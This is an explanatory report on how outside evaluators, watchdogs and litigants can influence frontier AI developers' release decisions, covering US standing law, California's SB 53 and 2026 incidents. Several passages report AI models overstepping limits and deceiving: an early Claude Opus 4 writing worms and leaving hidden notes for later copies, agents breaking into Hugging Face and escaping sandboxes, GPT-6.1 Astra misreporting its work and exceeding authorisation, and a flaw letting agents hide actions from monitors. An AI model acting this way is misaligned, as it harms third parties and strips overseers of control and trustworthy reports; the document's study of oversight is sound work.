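# How outside safety critics can influence AI developers' deployment decisions

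## Outside critics and the decisions they want to change

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each makes its own deployment decisions: whether to release a system, how widely to open access to it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to withdraw it. Outside critics are people and organisations beyond the developer's control who argue that a system is unsafe to deploy as planned. They include testing organisations, academics, campaign groups, local authorities and people whom a system has harmed. Their methods range from private letters to lawsuits, and several are much older than AI. For example, residents have long used environmental law to oppose roads and dams, and local groups have argued against nuclear reactors in licensing hearings.

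In a typical dispute, a nonprofit evaluator, which tests models for dangerous abilities, might get a few days with an unreleased model and find that it is good at breaking into computer networks. The evaluator thinks the developer should offer the model only to vetted users, such as security teams whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The developer thinks the filters it has added are good enough and plans to give the model to every subscriber. The two sides may agree on every test result and still disagree about how much protection the filters provide and who should bear the risk if they fail.

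In 2025, Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised the company not to deploy it, either to the public or to its own staff. Apollo had seen the model try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Apollo objected to how often the model deceived when deception was useful, in a passage quoted in the commentary *notes on claude 4 system card*, though it did not think this version capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic answered that the findings largely matched what its own staff had observed, and it released a later version to the public instead. Because Anthropic already knew much of what Apollo told it, outsiders cannot tell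 how far the advice changed the decision.

### How a developer decides to release a model

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a process with the usual three stages. During research, it trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, customers get it. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

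The standard for these reviews is a safety framework, in which the developer sets out which abilities it regards as dangerous and what safeguards they call for. A critic who holds a developer to its framework is relying on a document that the developer can rewrite. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra neared the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

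Outsiders have very little access to the training stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. Critics would then have specific claims to dispute, if the developer let them read the document.

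Outside critics influence deployment decisions mainly through tests before release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that two government bodies that test models before release, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems that developers then fixed. But fixing a problem is a smaller concession than changing a release plan, and short testing periods favour small concessions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. Under a standard that several evaluators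 have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Findings that arrive a week before launch can lead to a patch, but by then it is late to ask the developer to train the model differently.

Test results are also open to dispute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to show that test results mean much outside the test setting. Some researchers also worry that models notice when they are being tested and behave better. Developers can dismiss bad results, and critics good ones, by arguing that real use will differ.

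The company decides at final sign-off whether to release a system. It may consider an outsider's evidence, but Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. After release, anyone who uses the product or is harmed by it can become a critic, and critics then try to get the developer to narrow access or withdraw the system.

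### What a critic can ask for instead

Critics can usually propose a safer version of a planned release instead of accepting it or opposing it outright. The evaluator in the dispute above, for example, wants narrower access. OpenAI took this approach in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds software security flaws and helps fix them. The company initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

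Developers can also widen access in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote convincing fake news, and released one 8% of its size. It then released a version about a quarter of the full size and, in August, one half the full size. Between releases, outside research partners studied how people might misuse the model. Some AI researchers thought this was a sensible precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

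Added safeguards restrict the use of an ability but leave it in the model. For example, the model might decline requests from the general public for help with hacking. A developer could go further and remove a capability, for example by selling the same model without web browsing or the ability to run code. OpenAI now holds that developers should apply a similar restriction before release, by training frontier models with no live internet access. Developers can also change a model's behavior by training it differently. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained that model to stay within the scope that security researchers set for it.

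The remaining option is not to release the model. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. In a statement that CBS News quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that a model that keeps strictly within its scope may also give up too easily when a task gets difficult. Safer designs have drawbacks of this kind, and a developer can easily rebut a critic who ignores them. In all these examples OpenAI chose the safer design itself. It is harder for a critic to get such a design adopted when the developer prefers another.

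### Who the critics are

Outside critics differ in what they know, who pays them and what they can lose. Invited evaluators know the most, because the developer lets them examine models and sometimes documents that the public never sees, but they could lose that access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies. The terms of access vary widely between contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators with access like that of employees. METR got roughly that at Anthropic, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's arrangements fell well short, in a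 report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

To keep embedded evaluators independent, more than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked that no frontier company own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or tie payment to its findings. Anthropic's first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, also has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. A developer can also affect an evaluator's independence by choosing whom it meets. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo's assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

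Academics and independent researchers usually work from the released product and what the company publishes. They depend less on the developer's goodwill, but they can rarely find out the exact conditions of an internal test or whether the company softened a bad result. A company may also find them easier to ignore. Independent security researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. They said in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that the company at first disregarded their reports. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had acted immediately on flaws that such researchers raised.

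Campaign groups are funded by donations or members' fees and know mostly what is public. They can speak bluntly because they have no access to lose, and they tend to try to influence legislators. For example, in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

People and companies harmed by an AI system know the damage first-hand but often know very little about its cause, because the developer holds the records. A local authority may be in much the same position, but it also has public money and must answer to its residents. These categories can overlap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI tools, in July 2026, and by October Hugging Face was in talks with Anthropic about outside evaluation.

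Three other groups put pressure on developers but are not outside critics in this sense. Regulators and other public officials have legal powers that private critics lack. For example, California's attorney general used the authority of his office when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, a suit that ITPro mentions in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. CAISI is unusual because it is a federal body but tests models by agreement with their developers.

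A developer's own staff know far more than any outsider, but they risk their jobs by speaking up. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times reported that executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible. Rivals understand the technology as well as anyone, but they gain when a competitor delays, so their warnings are easy to dismiss even when they are right.

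### Some legal terms

A regulator is a public body with legal power to supervise an industry, for instance by demanding information, setting conditions or imposing fines. If a legislature passed a statute requiring developers to restrict dangerous models to vetted users, a regulator could enforce it. The evaluator in the dispute above could enforce it only if the statute contained a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties sue.

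The evaluator would also need standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim before a court. In US federal courts, a plaintiff must generally show that they have a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company whose servers a model has attacked can show such an injury, but an evaluator who expects the model to attack somebody's servers next month will usually find that much harder to do.

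Two kinds of court order matter when timing is critical. An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, so a court could use one to forbid a release. A stay suspends a decision, often an official one, while a court or agency hears a challenge to it. Opponents of a power station, for example, can ask for a stay of its licence. When a developer needs no official approval, there is none to suspend, so its critics must seek an injunction against the company.

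### The position in late 2026

Outsiders can ask a developer to change its plans, test its models by invitation, warn the public and publish, although some evaluators need the developer's consent to publish. They cannot stop a release on their own authority, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?*. No US federal AI law gives them that authority, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI legislation (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main proposals to block or shut down dangerous systems would give that power to officials. A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order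 a slowdown or shutdown.

The incidents of summer 2026 made the question urgent because the harm came before any release. The versions of OpenAI's models that broke into Hugging Face had never been available to the public, as Transformer pointed out in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the breach to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. An evaluator who receives a model a week before its launch gets it too late to prevent that kind of accident. Critics need to contest earlier decisions about training and internal use, which outsiders seldom see.

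Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill as it stands would probably not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model.

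## What leverage is, and who has stopped AI systems so far

Leverage is what a developer stands to lose by refusing a critic's demand. In the dispute over vetted users, for example, if the evaluator can only publish a critical report, the company risks some embarrassment and perhaps a few customers. The company has a much stronger reason to agree if the evaluator can ask a court to block the launch.

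### Degrees of influence

Outsiders' influence ranges from hearing about a decision to being able to stop it. The levels of influence differ mainly in what the developer has to do when it disagrees with the outsiders.

Critics have the least leverage when a developer only informs them. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability and said that the company had strengthened its protections. A reader who thought the protections too weak could object, but OpenAI did not have to reply.

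A developer hears critics when it takes comments before deciding. In September 2026, for example, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited public comment for six weeks, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note. Microsoft could still read every comment and leave the draft unchanged.

A developer that owes critics a reasoned answer can still go ahead with a release, but it has to explain in writing why it rejected the objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the company would record before a release who had challenged the decision, what they said, and whether it accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would see a summary. If the AI system later did serious harm, a public review would examine whether the company had answered the warning. A company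 could write a poor answer, but its critics could then dispute the specific reasons it gave.

A critic who can demand a review can make someone other than the developer re-examine the decision, and the developer has to cooperate. The legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the EU's AI Act comes close to giving critics this power. A panel of independent scientists can issue an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The EU's AI Office may then evaluate the model, and the European Commission may require the developer to give access to it. But the panel cannot compel access itself or require anyone to act on its findings.

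A critic who can get a condition imposed on an AI system can make the developer change the system or how it operates. In 2020 an Italian court ruled that the algorithm Deliveroo used to rank its riders was discriminatory and had to change. A company can appeal such a ruling, but if it loses, it must make the change or stop using the system.

The highest degree of leverage is the power to stop a system. In 2022 a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. An operator under such an order has to switch the system off even if it disagrees.

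### Leverage compared with control

Rosenbacke and colleagues use a stricter concept, control, which requires that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the system while that can still change the outcome. Where possible, these people should also be able to reverse the decision. By this definition, a critic comes close to having control only if they can impose a condition or a stop and learn of the problem in time. Being informed, heard or answered is not enough, and neither is an audit.

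In May 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised internet traffic from the company's test agents, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider with full legal power to halt those tests would probably have had no reason to use that power in May or June.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also require that the people with the power to stop a system have something to lose if they fail to use it. Leverage, as defined here, concerns only the developer's losses, but their example of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse suggests that the critic's willingness to act matters too. The Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but it never used the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. A company that expects its critics never to act has little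 to lose by refusing them. Leverage therefore depends on what the developer believes the critic will do, as well as on what the critic is allowed to do.

Even so, control is too narrow a test of outside influence. A critic might persuade a developer to restrict access to a model without having the power to block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops.

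Perez divides the power to stop a system into four parts: the technical means, the authority to use them, the evidence that justifies using them, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. He calls the last part "epistemic standing", which is different from legal standing to sue. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law on intimate images shared without consent, settles all four for a narrow problem. The platform can delete an image, and the law requires it to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. The person in the picture can make that request without going to court, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform's duty.

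Having the means and authority to stop a system may still not be enough. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened round his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The evidence that a frontier model needs to be halted is far less obvious, and the developer holds most of it, so a critic with the legal right to demand a halt may not know when one is needed.

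### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. The May 2026 version listed 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set 80 aside to develop his method, coded the remaining 1,400, and then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

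Two language models did the first round of coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each read the same reports on every incident and answered a fixed set of questions without seeing the other's answers. Perez decided some of the disagreements himself and settled the rest with rules that he had registered in advance. When no other rule applied, he chose the answer that was worse for his own argument. He found that nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In the other 241, these mechanisms did:

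| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The private decisions include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day after it began posting racist messages. The official orders include California's 2021 suspension of the testing permit held by Pony.ai, a driverless car company. Technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest.

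The 80% can include cases in which companies acted, because Perez did not count a later apology, patch or lawsuit, or a withdrawal after the harm was over, as stopping the system. This distinction is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop, but a Californian shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a small child does not. Withdrawing a product after an accident is the kind of deployment decision that outside critics want to influence, so the study probably understates how often such decisions change.

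Courts stopped systems in 41 incidents, about 3% of the total. In 28 of these, the grounds came from public law (administrative, constitutional, criminal or human rights law). The other 13 rested on private law, such as contract or injury claims. This split is by legal grounds rather than by who brought the case, so it doesn't measure how much private critics achieve in court. Deanna Amato, for example, brought one of the public-law cases as an individual, challenging a debt that the Australian government had calculated with an automated system. The court set her debt aside in 2019, but the government had already stopped using the method to raise debts, so the ruling "stopped" the system only in a loose sense.

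### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez next asked whether anything could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nothing did. He judged that a stop was available but unused in 340 of them, and possible only in principle in the other 632. In 506 of those 632 (80%), the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to require their use. In the remaining 126, someone would have had to build the technology first.

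COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is one of his examples of missing authority. US courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt its use, and no other body stepped in. The critics had good evidence and were heard, but that is still fairly low among the degrees of influence.

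The pattern reverses for the systems that most worry critics of frontier AI. Legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases of economic harm but in only 20% of the cases of physical harm. It was missing in 87% of the cases involving systems with little autonomy, and in 14% of those involving agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. For agents, the usual problem was that nobody had the technical means to stop them, so giving outsiders a legal right to demand a stop would not by itself have helped in those cases. But there were only 35 such cases involving agents, mostly vehicles and robots, and Perez had not planned this comparison in advance.

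The finding about legal authority also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, because he thinks the missing element is a duty to take the material down. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content is not technically feasible either, and that some readers would call many of these cases technical. Both models cited the rule when explaining their coding of 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were counted as technical, the share of legal gaps would fall from 80% to about 41%. The claim that legal authority is usually missing is therefore much weaker than the claim that harmful systems usually keep running.

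Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases have the same answer, as they do here. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed his coding of five. Still, nothing stopped the system in 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, so the main result does not depend on how he settled disagreements.

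The database also contains only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a system that someone quietly switched off before it did harm. Public harms such as deepfakes get more attention than failures inside a company. Nobody knows what share of all AI incidents the database captures, so the 80% applies to known failures, not to AI systems in general.

The study's most important limitation for the question of outside influence is that it does not measure who prompted each stop. The original coding scheme asked who triggered the stop, but Perez did not score the answers separately. A company that withdraws a chatbot may be responding to its own engineers, angry users or a journalist's call, and the study would count any of these cases among the 76 private decisions. An agency's order may likewise have started with a resident's complaint. The study shows which institution acted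 last, but not whether critics influenced that institution or how much.

### Who was behind the pauses of 2026

OpenAI delayed, limited or shelved several models in 2026. Enough is public about each decision to ask whether outsiders compelled it, prompted it or played no known part.

The US government asked OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so under protest, releasing it in July. Perez attributes the government's influence to the voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, so the government had leverage without a formal power to stop the release. The government did compel Anthropic that month with a directive barring foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing both from everyone. Private critics have neither the government's legal powers nor its importance to these companies.

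OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. On 7 August the company said that, based on its own evaluations, it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links these steps to both the breach at Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer-facing products.

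Hugging Face, a private company with no legal authority over OpenAI, used its own defences to detect and stop the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents before it knew where the attack came from. The breach became one of the reasons for the August pause. But no public account shows Hugging Face asking OpenAI to pause its training, and OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face seems to have helped prompt the pause by being attacked, rather than by persuading OpenAI to change its plans before anyone was harmed.

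Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. In a related decision, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers when it released the model in September. The public accounts do not identify an outside critic who asked for either decision.

Another pause began on 20 September. A research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule covered this run, the teams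 seem to have missed the limit by about two hours. The rule was internal, and no outsider could enforce it.

OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after fixing these flaws and 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI started and ended the pause itself, and there is no sign that it needed anyone else's approval to restart.

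Outside evaluators appear to have prompted repairs to OpenAI's safeguards, but nothing public connects their review to the decision to pause. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

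OpenAI made the most striking of these decisions when it gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. It had intended to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, for difficult tasks with less human help. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also exceeded what users had authorised and tried to use external tools when that was unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name.

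No outsider played a known part in that decision. The available accounts describe OpenAI's staff testing the model against the company's own standard. The UK AI Security Institute had found that, in simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software other people rely on. But the reports do not present this as a reason for shelving its successor. After a summer of incidents and public criticism, OpenAI may well have expected a bad release to harm it more than usual, which would be a diffuse form of leverage.

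## Who may complain or sue

A law that requires a developer to take safety precautions can still give outside critics very little leverage if only a public official may enforce it. Critics can send the official their evidence, but if the official does nothing, they usually have nowhere else to take it, and the developer knows this.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to make misleading statements about whether they comply. Before the law took effect, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment.

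### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to use the new law within weeks. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as its first with "high" cybersecurity risk. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's own framework called for special safeguards at that level to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Midas said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

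OpenAI answered that Midas had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

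Midas argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, so the company could not rule out the same ability in the newer one. It also said OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and published its interpretation only when it released the product. A judge could have settled what the framework meant and whether the indirect tests were good enough, but Midas had no way to bring the question before one. Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that does not follow its framework, but only the attorney general can sue for it. The section does not require him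 to investigate a complaint or explain why he has not. Its only remedy is a financial penalty, which would not by itself have taken the model off the market.

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A week later Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating Elon Musk's company xAI and had sent it a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok. The programme has no known connection to the Midas complaint.

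The state's later action against OpenAI concerned the July breach at Hugging Face. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

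CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, both under laws much older and broader than SB 53. One is for public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community. The other is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Private parties can also sue under both laws, but only if they have suffered harm of their own, which means a special injury for a public nuisance claim and lost money or property for an unfair competition claim. A watchdog group that objects to a release will rarely have suffered either.

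### What the state laws leave out

SB 53 might not have helped critics much after the breach anyway. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Before the bill passed, amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and excused misleading statements that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. A developer with an ambiguous framework could rely on that excuse if the state accused it of misleading the public. The excuse does not cover a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

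Critics also see only part of what the law makes developers disclose. *SB 53* exempts from public-records requests both incident reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Midas could build its case because OpenAI's framework and safety report were public, but it could hardly have done so for a model used only in-house.

Employees have slightly more power. They can sue to enforce the law's whistleblower protections, but a court can grant them only an injunction and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Such a suit may save the job of someone who reports a dangerous model, but it does not let them challenge the model's release.

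The April 2024 text of SB 1047, a stricter California bill, also left it to the attorney general to recover penalties, and proposed a new state division to receive reports of safety incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives its attorney general the same role, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Perez found that state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, without giving anyone the power to halt a system. Of the 40 AI laws, standards and similar instruments he surveyed worldwide, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system.

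Officials may also have economic reasons not to act against AI developers. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all US venture capital, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, and at least eight other states were already suing it over ChatGPT's effects on users. But he sued after a widely reported attack on a real company, whereas Midas complained about a possible violation that had not visibly hurt anyone.

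### Standing in the federal courts

Legislators could let critics enforce these duties themselves by creating a private right of action. In federal court, a critic would also need a personal stake in the dispute, because Article III of the US Constitution requires one.

The Supreme Court set out the modern three-part test for standing to sue in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), in which wildlife groups challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. The plaintiff must have an injury of its own, that injury must not result from the independent choices of somebody else, and a ruling in the plaintiff's favour must be likely to remedy it.

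Two members of the groups said that projects in Egypt and Sri Lanka threatened animals they hoped to see on future visits. They had no dates in mind, and the Court held that such "some day" intentions did not make the injury imminent. Justice Kennedy agreed, but acknowledged that it might seem trivial to require the members to buy plane tickets. The groups also argued that anyone who works with a species should be able to sue to protect it. The Court called this "beyond all reason", because a keeper of Asian elephants at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a project in Sri Lanka.

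Congress had expressly allowed "any person" to sue to enforce the Endangered Species Act. The majority held that people suing under such a clause still had to show an injury. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress could transfer the duty to enforce the law from the president to the courts. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, called the decision a "slash-and-burn expedition through the law of environmental standing".

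The Court applied the same rule to a suit against a private company in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Federal law let consumers sue over carelessly kept credit files, and a jury awarded the group more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only 1,853 of them could sue over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent reports on them to other businesses. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in the company's own files, and the Court thought they did no more harm than an insulting letter left in a desk drawer.

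The majority said that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", but cannot by itself support a claim for damages. Critics of a planned release may therefore still be able to sue, because they want an injunction.

Article III's injury requirement applies only in federal courts, so a state can let people with no personal injury sue in its own courts if its constitution allows it. California therefore had more freedom than Congress to let critics sue to enforce SB 53, but chose not to.

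### A researcher who fears a catastrophe

Suppose Congress banned the release of frontier models without adequate safeguards and let anyone sue to enforce the ban. A researcher believes a planned release would break this law and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 1% of the population. That is an alarming risk for a society to take, but the researcher's own chance of being killed by the release is 1 in a million.

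The researcher would have trouble with every part of the test. A professional interest in AI safety would not support a claim, just as the zookeeper's interest in elephants did not in *Lujan*. The fact that everyone else faces the same danger would not rule out a claim, since the Court in *Lujan* accepted that many people can suffer a concrete injury at once. But the danger to the researcher would still have to be imminent and substantial. If the fear is that criminals will misuse the model, the developer will argue that independent third parties would cause the harm. It will also argue that an injunction would achieve little because a rival is about to release something similar. Four of the justices in *Lujan* accepted a comparable argument, that withdrawing a US agency's funding from the project in Sri Lanka might have changed nothing because the agency had provided less than 10% of the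 total.

The researcher's best precedent is probably *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had allowed farmers and other users some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much and that the extra ultraviolet radiation would harm its members. The EPA estimated that the rule gave each person a 1 in 129,000 lifetime chance of developing a nonfatal skin cancer, while an industry group estimated 1 in 200,000. The court held that either figure was enough for standing.

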